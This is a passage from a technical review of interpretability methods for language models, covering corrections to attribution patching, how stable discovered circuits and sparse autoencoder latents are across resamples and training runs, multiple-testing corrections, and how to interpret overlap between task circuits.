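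Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. RelP's scores generally correlated more strongly with real patching than attribution patching's did. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had also found attribution patching unreliable. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP.

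That is a striking improvement, but a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are the right size, since doubling them all leaves it unchanged. It can also depend heavily on a few extreme values, so a correlation near zero might mean that attribution patching got most MLP outputs wrong, or that it got one very wrong.

In a second test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits of SAE latents chosen by RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as those chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP needed much less computation. For circuits of individual neurons, RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients.

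Gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because the attention rule treats attention weights as constants. A query or key affects the output only through those weights, so the rule gives every query and key a score of zero. It also removes credit from earlier components that work by changing where later heads attend, as some heads in the IOI circuit do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that attention needs more careful rules. AtP\* is better for scoring queries and keys because it calculates the change in attention weights.

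RelP also fails on the clipped function. At $x = 2$, the ReLU that creates the corner is off, so RelP's rule for ReLUs passes no credit through it.

### How the four repairs compare

There is little direct evidence on how RelP compares with the other three. Zhang and Wang left it out of their main comparison because it scores different units, and the preprint on guided correction doesn't test it. The compute requirements below are therefore easier to compare than the accuracy results, which come from different tasks and components.

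| Method | Cost | Error it addresses | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | Attribution patching, plus less than two forward passes for the softmax and up to one backward pass per layer for GradDrop | Saturated attention; direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel | Pythia-12B |
| Second-order correction | Almost three times attribution patching for one step over all components; two backward passes per step for each component done separately | Curvature along the patch | Gemma-2-9B |
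| Guided correction | Attribution patching, plus 256 real patches per layer on one prompt, or 1,600 calibration measurements across prompts | Errors that many components share, or that recur across prompts | Qwen3-32B on one prompt, Qwen3-8B across prompts |
| Relevance patching | The same as attribution patching | Misleading gradients through activation functions and normalization | Qwen2-7B |

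## How sampling and cutoffs change the list of features

The corrections in the last section bring a feature's score on each prompt closer to its true effect. But even with exact scores, the list of features can change with the sample of prompts, because a feature's true effect differs from prompt to prompt. When a cutoff is then applied to the average scores, a small difference in a feature's average can decide whether it is listed.

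Suppose two connections in a model have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each effect varies across prompts by half its mean, as was typical in the exact measurements on GPT-2 small. With 100 prompts, each average is typically off by about 0.05, and the gap between them by about 0.07 if the two vary independently. The weaker connection then ranks higher in about 39% of samples. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 3,300 prompts.

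Near-ties at the cutoff can make two lists look quite different. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections, 60 of which are far above the cutoff, and the other 40 are drawn from 80 candidates with almost equal scores. Lists made from two samples of prompts will have about 20 of those 40 in common. The two lists then share 80 connections out of 120, a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, even though both include all 60 connections that are far above the cutoff.

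### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on its sample. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts at random, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear. They drew 100 such datasets, ran the whole circuit search on each, and compared every pair of circuits. The search used EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients over blends of two prompts. They also ran the search on newly generated prompts and on reworded ones.

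The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement and greater-than, and the models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the average overlap between circuits. The last column is the share of prompts on which a circuit found on resampled prompts gave a different answer than the full model.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Reworded prompts | Circuit error |
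|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run | 8% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run | 80% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run | 75% |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |

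Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of these eight settings, only agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with every resample giving the same circuit.

According to the error column, four of the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on at least 66% of prompts. They are poor explanations of the model, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The greater-than results are better evidence, since those circuits match the model on 79% of prompts and still overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42.

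Resampling the same prompts also changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This is odd, because two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take the result to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, but a gap this large suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, such as their size. The errors also suggest this. On IOI in Llama, the error was 66% with resampled prompts and only 15% with new ones.

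Approximation makes the problem worse. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often larger than the mean, rather than about half of it. Doubling the standard deviation relative to the mean quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision. Exact effects take so much computation that the researchers measured them only in GPT-2 small, on IOI and greater-than. We therefore don't know how much of the instability in Llama comes from the model and how much from the gradient estimates.

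A circuit can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. If a connection is saturated on every prompt, a gradient method will miss it in all 100 resamples, and the overlap will still be perfect.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the method. For Llama Instruct, they tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On greater-than, the lowest overlap was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 connections, which implies that they shared three connections. On IOI, the lowest was 0.071, between circuits of 6 and 9 connections, which means they shared one.

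Overlaps this low are partly due to the circuits' different sizes. Even if all 10 connections in the smaller circuit had been among the 28 in the larger one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. Still, sharing three out of ten is a poor match for two circuits meant to explain the same behavior. Their errors were almost identical, at 20% and 19%, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. We would expect this if several circuits explained the behavior equally well, but it could also mean that circuits this small all explain equally little of it.

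The circuit also depends on the choice of contrasting prompt. In GPT-2 small, the researchers created the contrast by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the amplitude, and the overlaps varied most at about 0.2. Small and large disturbances affect the model differently, so some of this variation comes from measuring a different effect rather than from measurement error.

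Some connections recurred across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which were found with many different settings. The searches selected 464 of the model's 32,491 connections at least once. Only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, but the most common, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Jaccard overlap counts every connection equally, so it can hide a small set of connections that recur often. Researchers could report how often each connection appears across resamples, which is more informative than a single circuit.

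### Mixing prompt templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) responds to these findings, attributing part of the variation to the prompts and part to EAP-IG. Datasets for these tasks usually mix several templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names or nouns. Wu and colleagues found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

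Mixing templates can produce variation even if nothing varies within a template. Suppose a connection has an effect of 1 on every prompt from some templates, which make up 80% of the prompts, and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, or half the mean, which is typical for exact effects. A sample with a different share of each template would change the averages and possibly the list of features. Mixing templates can't explain all the variation, because effects also vary across the greater-than prompts, which share one sentence pattern.

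Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since a task can appear in countless templates. They take the separate circuits as a sign that the model uses redundant algorithms. Some of the difference between circuits may instead come from which word the researchers change between prompts. In the template "The [noun] from the [nouns]", they change the number of the first noun, so attention heads have to carry that information to the end of the prompt. In "The [nouns] said the [noun]", they change the last word, so the information is already at the end. A model with a single algorithm for agreement could still use different connections in these two cases.

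A circuit found on one sentence may not work as expected on another. In one example, researchers found a circuit on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage a plural verb, but the patch made the model favor singular verbs. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that such models would use one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the increase doesn't show that the models used the same algorithm across templates.

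### Weighting each gradient by the actual change

EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step between the two prompts the same weight, but an activation inside the network may change very little in one step and a lot in the next. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that actually takes place. If $a^k$ is the activation after step $k$ of $K$, and $g^k$ is the metric's gradient with respect to it, the two scores are

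$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

In an earlier example, the activation was $h = x^2$, the output was $h^2$, and EAP-IG converged to 2/3 when the true change was 1. CEAP converges to 1 and gives about 0.99 with the 200 steps that Wu and colleagues used.

The error can also change a ranking. Suppose the output is $h^2$ plus a separate term, $0.8x$, and $x$ moves from 0 to 1. Patching $h$ changes the output by 1, and patching the other term changes it by 0.8. EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order, with scores of 0.67 and 0.8, while CEAP scores them about 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate terms like these, the score underlying CEAP always ranks components correctly, but the score underlying EAP-IG does not always do so. The proof doesn't cover outputs in which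 components interact, as backup heads do.

The stability test drew four sets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000 per task, then compared the four resulting circuits within each template. It used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and they reproduced the model's behavior about as well. CEAP therefore seems a sensible replacement for EAP-IG, since it takes about the same compute, but it doesn't remove the variation between prompts or templates.

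They also warn against comparing circuits by their scores on single prompts. The usual score divides the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's output. When the full model's output hardly changes, a small absolute error becomes a large relative error. On one agreement prompt, the relative error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 when the circuit grew.

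### False positives and inflated top scores

Searching through many features also produces false positives. Suppose a researcher tests each of the 24,576 latents in an SAE for a link to some behavior, and none of them has one. A test at the 5% level will still flag about 1,229 of them. Someone who then reads the texts that activate these latents will probably find a plausible explanation for some of these false links.

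The highest scores also tend to be too high. Each measured score is a true effect plus an error, and a feature is more likely to reach the top of the list if its error is positive. Among 24,576 irrelevant latents, the highest-scoring one will typically be about four standard errors above zero. Real effects are inflated too. If true effects and errors follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero, a feature's true effect is on average half its measured one. Measuring the selected features again on new prompts, as Guo and colleagues did for their sets of latents, corrects the size of the effects but doesn't recover features that missed the cutoff.

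The simplest protection against false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 24,576 latents, a 5% level becomes about 0.0002%, and a latent must score about 4.75 standard errors from zero to make the list. The chance of one or more false positives is then at most 5%. However, a latent whose true effect is three standard errors would pass only about 4% of the time, so the list will omit many real but weaker effects.

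Researchers who can tolerate a few errors can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are false positives. At a rate of 10%, a list of 200 latents should contain about 20 false positives at most, on average. The usual procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the latents from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the latent has no link to the behavior). It keeps the longest list of $k$ latents for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the chosen rate and $m$ is the number of tests. To keep 200 of 24,576 latents at a rate of 10%, the 200th p-value must be at most 0.08%, a cutoff about 400 times more lenient than Bonferroni's. But the standard guarantee doesn't hold for every kind of correlation between tests, and SAE latents are often correlated.

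### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Knockoffs handle correlated features by giving each one a fake copy to compete with. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other real features, but contain no additional information about the outcome. The researcher fits one model to predict the outcome from the real features and the copies together, and scores each feature by

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

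where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the coefficients of the real feature and its copy. If a feature is irrelevant, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of the number of irrelevant ones above $t$. The method uses the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

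Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to Pythia-70M and 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled as positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158.

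The guarantee depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate bell curve, which fits SAE latents poorly because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked latent, for example, fires on only 5% of the sentences. If the prediction model can distinguish the real latents from the copies, the stated 10% may be wrong.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no signal about sentiment, which doesn't follow. The method limits how many of the selected latents are false, but it can still miss relevant ones, including latents whose information is also available from others. Enkhbayar supports the conclusion by reporting that the selected latents' average $W$ was 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rest. Part of that gap arises because the method selects latents with a high $W$. Picking the top quarter of pure noise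 would give a ratio of about 2. Replication would be stronger evidence, since all the results come from one random seed. The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% was also measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier.

Even with perfect copies, the guarantee would cover only association, because a "false discovery" here means a latent with no true link to the label. The labels describe the sentences, and Enkhbayar never intervened on Pythia or measured its output, so a latent can pass whether or not the model uses it. For example, the "keys" latent in GPT-2 small passed a correction for 24,576 tests, but removing it didn't help.

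Researchers can protect causal claims with the same corrections by applying them to measured intervention effects. They are then testing whether zeroing a latent changes the output on average. With enough prompts, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant, so an interval for the effect's size is usually more helpful than a yes-or-no answer.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. But people often run some patches, look at the result, and run more if it's unclear. If they check five times, evenly spaced, and stop as soon as the confidence interval excludes zero, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

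Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using confidence sequences for ablation and patching experiments. A confidence sequence gives an interval $C_n$ after every prompt, such that

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the true average effect and $\delta$ is the allowed error rate. Since all the intervals are correct together with 95% probability, the researcher can check after every prompt and stop at any time.

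This protection makes the intervals wider. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard fixed-sample interval (Hoeffding's) extends 0.030 on either side of the average after 2,000 prompts, while the simplest confidence sequence extends 0.070. Asiaee recommends a version based on betting, which adapts to how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method rules out any value whose gambler reaches $20. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended only about 0.005 on either side.

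Asiaee tested the method on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small, measuring how much of the original logit difference each circuit restored. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,875. The method can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still reflects the original mix.

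Scanning many features requires a correction here too, because the interval for the best-looking one is too optimistic. Asiaee suggests Bonferroni, which divides $\delta$ by the number of features. This makes a fixed-sample Hoeffding interval only about 1.5 times as wide for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and a little less than twice as wide for 24,576 latents.

The intervals apply only to the chosen metric and interventions. Asiaee counts negative values as 0 to keep scores between 0 and 1, and this can hide harmful effects. If a patch scores 50% on half the prompts and −50% on the other half, its true average is 0, but the recorded average is 25%. The intervals also don't identify a unique circuit. The 3-head and 13-head circuits both passed a 95% threshold, so measuring either one precisely doesn't show which heads belong on the list.

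### Important latents that change between training runs

So far the set of candidate features has stayed fixed. With SAEs, the dictionary is partly random because training starts from random weights. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in seven of ten models the most important latents tended not to reappear in every training run, contrary to what we might expect.

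In one experiment, researchers trained several TopK SAEs on the same middle-layer activations of each model they studied, changing only the random seed. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they zeroed each one. A latent counted as matched if another run had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

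The cause is a single direction in the activations. Many language models produce huge values, called massive activations, in a few positions of the activation vector on certain tokens, often the first one. These tokens attract attention from later ones. The values are so large that one direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied.

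An SAE can rebuild PC1 with one latent that points along it, or with several latents whose other components cancel out. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, and consider two latents with directions

$$d_\pm = \tfrac{1}{4}v \pm \tfrac{\sqrt{15}}{4}u.$$

If both latents fire with strength $2s$, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is exactly $sv$. Another training run can use a different direction in place of $u$ and do equally well. The new latents have a cosine similarity of 0.06 with the old ones, so they count as completely different. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strength, and does not favor one solution over another.

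This also explains why these latents look so important. Zeroing one of the pair leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled, so the squared error is $4s^2$, compared with $s^2$ when both are gone. The ablation score therefore mostly measures the broken cancellation rather than information the latent carries. As a check, removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent in four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. The latents that jointly rebuild PC1 make up about 1% of each dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them are shared between runs.

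Delisle and Tan tried three remedies, including a penalty on total activation strength. The penalty discourages cancelling latents because the pair above needs a total strength of $4s$, while a single aligned latent needs only $s$. In GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The explanation may be incomplete, though, because the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300. These latents became more consistent between runs instead of disappearing. The penalty also favors absorption, a problem in which a latent for a specific word takes over a more general concept.

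Another remedy, called bypass, subtracts PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the output. For an existing SAE, the remedy is to drop latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, which removes 0.7–3.9% of the active dictionary. The table shows the share of latents with a match in another run.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned latents dropped | Top 50, bypass |
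|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Dropping the aligned latents is the easier option, since it needs no retraining and works about as well. It also gave more useful lists. The researchers chose five latents from each top 50 and patched them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", without reacting to a change in an irrelevant noun. With the original rankings, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After dropping the aligned latents, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively, so most attempts still failed.

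The two Gemma models didn't have the problem when latents were ranked by zero ablation, which fits the explanation because PC1 is less dominant in them. But they did have it when latents were ranked by gradient times activation. Only 45.5% of the top 50 were then shared in Gemma-2-2B and 16.0% in Gemma-2-9B, both below the rate for the whole dictionary.

The replacement value also matters. The researchers replaced each positive strength with another positive value that the same latent takes elsewhere, instead of zeroing the latent. Sharing among the top 50 was then 83.0% in GPT-2 without any other repair, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

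It is less clear how far this affects the SAEs that most researchers download. Delisle and Tan trained their own, with fairly small dictionaries and five million tokens of text. For public SAEs, they compared the overall reconstruction error with the error outside PC1 but did not test whether the top latents recur. The two errors were close in several public sets, including OpenAI's for GPT-2, which normalize each token's activation first. They differed by a factor of about two in Google's Gemma Scope 2. The gap was much larger in one of Delisle and Tan's own Qwen SAEs, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

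None of these checks makes a dictionary fully reproducible. Even after bypass, only 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run, so a researcher should look for a particular latent in a second SAE before naming it as part of a task.

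## What wrong assignments do to comparisons between tasks

Researchers often compare tasks by how much their lists of important features overlap. They conclude from a large overlap that the model uses the same parts for both tasks, and from a small one that it uses separate parts. The overlap also depends on errors in the lists. Errors that differ from list to list make tasks look more separate than they are, and errors that recur on every list make unrelated tasks look alike.

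### How errors change the overlap

Suppose two tasks use exactly the same 1,000 features. A researcher makes a list of 1,000 for each task. Each list recovers a share $r$ of the true features, and wrong ones fill the remaining places. If the errors are independent, a true feature is on both lists with probability $r^2$, so the lists share about $1{,}000\,r^2$ features. Wrong entries rarely coincide when there are many candidates, so the expected Jaccard overlap is about

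$$J \approx \frac{r^2}{2 - r^2}.$$

At $r = 0.9$ the overlap is 0.68, and at $r = 0.6$ it is only 0.22, although the tasks use identical features.

Suppose two tasks have nothing in common, but both lists include the same 300 general-purpose features, which the model needs for almost any text. That is 300 shared features out of 1,700, an overlap of 0.18. A researcher who saw overlaps of 0.22 and 0.18 would probably treat the two pairs of tasks as about equally related.

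Lists of uneven quality can also make tasks look different when they aren't. Suppose tasks A, B and C all use the same features, and their lists recover 90%, 90% and 50% of them. A and B then overlap by 0.68 and A and C by 0.29, so C appears to use different features. Uneven length has a similar effect, since a list of 200 can't overlap with a list of 2,000 by more than 0.10.

The formula assumes that every true feature is equally easy to find. If every list contains the same 600 strong features and omits the same 400 weak ones, the overlap is 600/1,400, or 0.43, instead of 0.22. The overlap between real lists is probably between these two values.

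### What to compare an overlap with

The most useful comparison is with two lists for the same task, made from separate sets of prompts. For lists of equal length, let $q$ be the share of one list that also appears on the other, which is $2J/(1+J)$. If tasks A and B truly share a fraction $s$ of their features, then $q_{AB}$ is about $s\,r_A r_B$, while two lists for task A share about $r_A^2$. Dividing removes the unknown recovery rates:

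$$s \approx \frac{q_{AB}}{\sqrt{q_{AA}\,q_{BB}}}.$$

For A and C in the example above, this gives $0.45/\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.25} = 1$, which is correct. The correction can matter a lot in practice. Some of the circuits from resampled prompts in the last section overlapped by only 0.33, so an overlap of 0.3 between two different tasks' circuits would have been close to the maximum.

Comparing repeat lists only reveals errors that change between repeats. If a method puts the same 300 general-purpose features on every list, the repeats will agree on them. The overlap between lists for clearly unrelated tasks gives a rough idea of how many such features there are.

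Comparing the overlap with chance is a weaker test. Two random lists that each contain a share $f$ of all units have an expected overlap of about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.0005 for the top 0.1% of units, 0.05 for the top 10% and 0.25 for the top 40%. An overlap far above chance doesn't show that two tasks share anything specific, because important units tend to be of certain types and in certain layers. Random lists matched for type and layer are a fairer baseline. They are also useful in ablation experiments, since removing any 1,000 neurons may worsen a model's performance.

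### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani made several of these comparisons in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC's school science questions. They scored units on 1,000 prompts per task with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). In their main results, a task's circuit consists of the units that score in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

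A circuit is consistent if the same units matter from prompt to prompt. If $C_i$ is the top 10% on prompt $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit, they measure

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

the average share of a single prompt's list that the circuit covers.

A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. With $\Delta_A^B$ as the drop in accuracy on task A after zeroing task B's circuit, the specificity gap is

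$$\Delta_A^A - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

They also measured necessity, which is how much more accuracy the model loses from zeroing the set than from zeroing a matched random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

| Units and method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
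| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave the same pattern.

The very low reuse of neurons may partly reflect how reuse is measured. A neuron in the top 10% on 45% of prompts appears there 4.5 times as often as expected by chance, but it isn't counted as reused because the cutoff is half of the prompts. The scores for single prompts are also gradient estimates, so errors could keep a neuron that matters on every prompt out of many of the top-10% lists. The measure can't distinguish these errors from a model that really uses different neurons on different prompts.

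Li and Subramani ran the same tests on SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and found that the latents behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for that model's neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. The latent circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to read through.

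The IOI latents are an example of a wrong assignment. 256 latents were each in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts, and a researcher would naturally call them the IOI latents. Zeroing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But zeroing each prompt's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick the name differ from sentence to sentence. Keeping only the latents that recur across prompts had therefore excluded the ones that pick the name.

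### When the method matters more than the task

The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more when they came from the same method, by an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP.

Overlaps between tasks are comparable only when the same method produced all the lists, because RelP and EAP-IG measure somewhat different things. RelP gives no credit to heads that work by changing where later heads attend. Li and Subramani also computed RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages over blends of the original and corrupted prompts. Disagreement between the two methods therefore doesn't mean that one of them is mostly wrong.

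Much of the 0.56 comes from the types of units that EAP-IG selects. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its average circuit contains about 23 components, 22 of which are MLP blocks. Two random circuits with this composition would share about 19 components, an overlap of 0.70. The actual circuits shared about 20, an overlap of 0.77, so their composition accounts for nearly all of the overlap.

In Llama-3.2-3B, composition explains less of the overlap between circuits. An average circuit has about 38 of the model's 672 heads and 20 of its 28 MLP blocks. Random circuits with that composition would overlap by about 0.17, and the actual ones overlapped by about 0.35. So the tasks share more components than circuit composition alone would predict, though far fewer than an overlap of 0.56 suggests.

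The small number of MLP blocks also affects the ablation results. In Gemma-2-2B, only about four MLP blocks remain outside an average circuit, so no random set can match its composition. The necessity figures for the Gemma models are therefore probably too high. It is also unsurprising that these circuits aren't specific, since removing nearly every MLP block would ruin performance on almost any task.

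The near-zero Jaccard overlaps between neuron circuits for different tasks have the opposite problem. They greatly understate how much the circuits share, because the circuits have very different sizes. In Gemma-2-2B, the ARC Challenge circuit had about 173 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900, so their overlap couldn't exceed 0.025 even if the CopyColors circuit contained every ARC Challenge neuron. On average, another task's circuit contained 63 of the 173. Even if the closely related ARC Easy circuit contained all 173, the other four would contain an average of about 35, or a fifth, compared with about 1% by chance.

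Their specificity holds despite this objection. Zeroing those 173 neurons, out of 239,616, reduced the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge by at least 55%. Zeroing other tasks' circuits, which were about 15 times as large on average, reduced it by no more than 31%.

### Neuron overlap across 46 tasks

In the August 2026 preprint *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues argue from neuron overlap that language models divide cognition roughly as the human brain does, with largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

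The gap held in each of the six models and at every cutoff they tried, but its size depended heavily on the cutoff.

| Neurons kept | Chance | Different domains | Same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

At every cutoff, tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. At the top 5%, they share nearly as many as tasks in the same domain do. The claim that these tasks use largely separate neurons therefore applies only to the few highest-scoring neurons, not to all the neurons that affect the answer.

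Han and colleagues don't report repeat lists for the same task, which makes the 12.9% hard to interpret. The correction above would imply that tasks in the same domain share about a quarter of their top neurons if two lists for one task overlapped by 0.8, and nearly two thirds if they overlapped by only 0.22. List quality may also vary between tasks, since the number of prompt pairs ranged from 204 to 2,664. But independent errors alone can't explain the difference between 12.9% and 3.0% unless the lists in some domains are much noisier than in others.

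A bigger worry is that tasks in the same domain use similar prompts. For example, seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks share a template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues tested whether this similarity could explain the result. Grouping tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by the similarity of their sentence embeddings scored 0.39. After they controlled for embedding similarity, tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than tasks in different domains, but the effect was about a third as large as when they controlled for simpler measures of shared vocabulary.

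They also ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. The lists separated language from everything else, but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the four groups, although GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides its ability to reason.

The ablation results are more convincing than the overlaps because they don't depend on how overlap is measured. Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced their values with those from a version with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Lists from other domains are a stricter control than random neurons because they also contain high-scoring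 neurons. The result was uncertain only for social reasoning, whose neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The comparison with the brain is less secure. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner, so their assignment to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

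### Overlap before any training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M from scratch and used the same kind of attribution patching to record the top 1% of neurons (983) for each task at every step. Two of their tasks test whether the model matches "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns. Before the first update, when the weights were still random, the lists for these two tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance.

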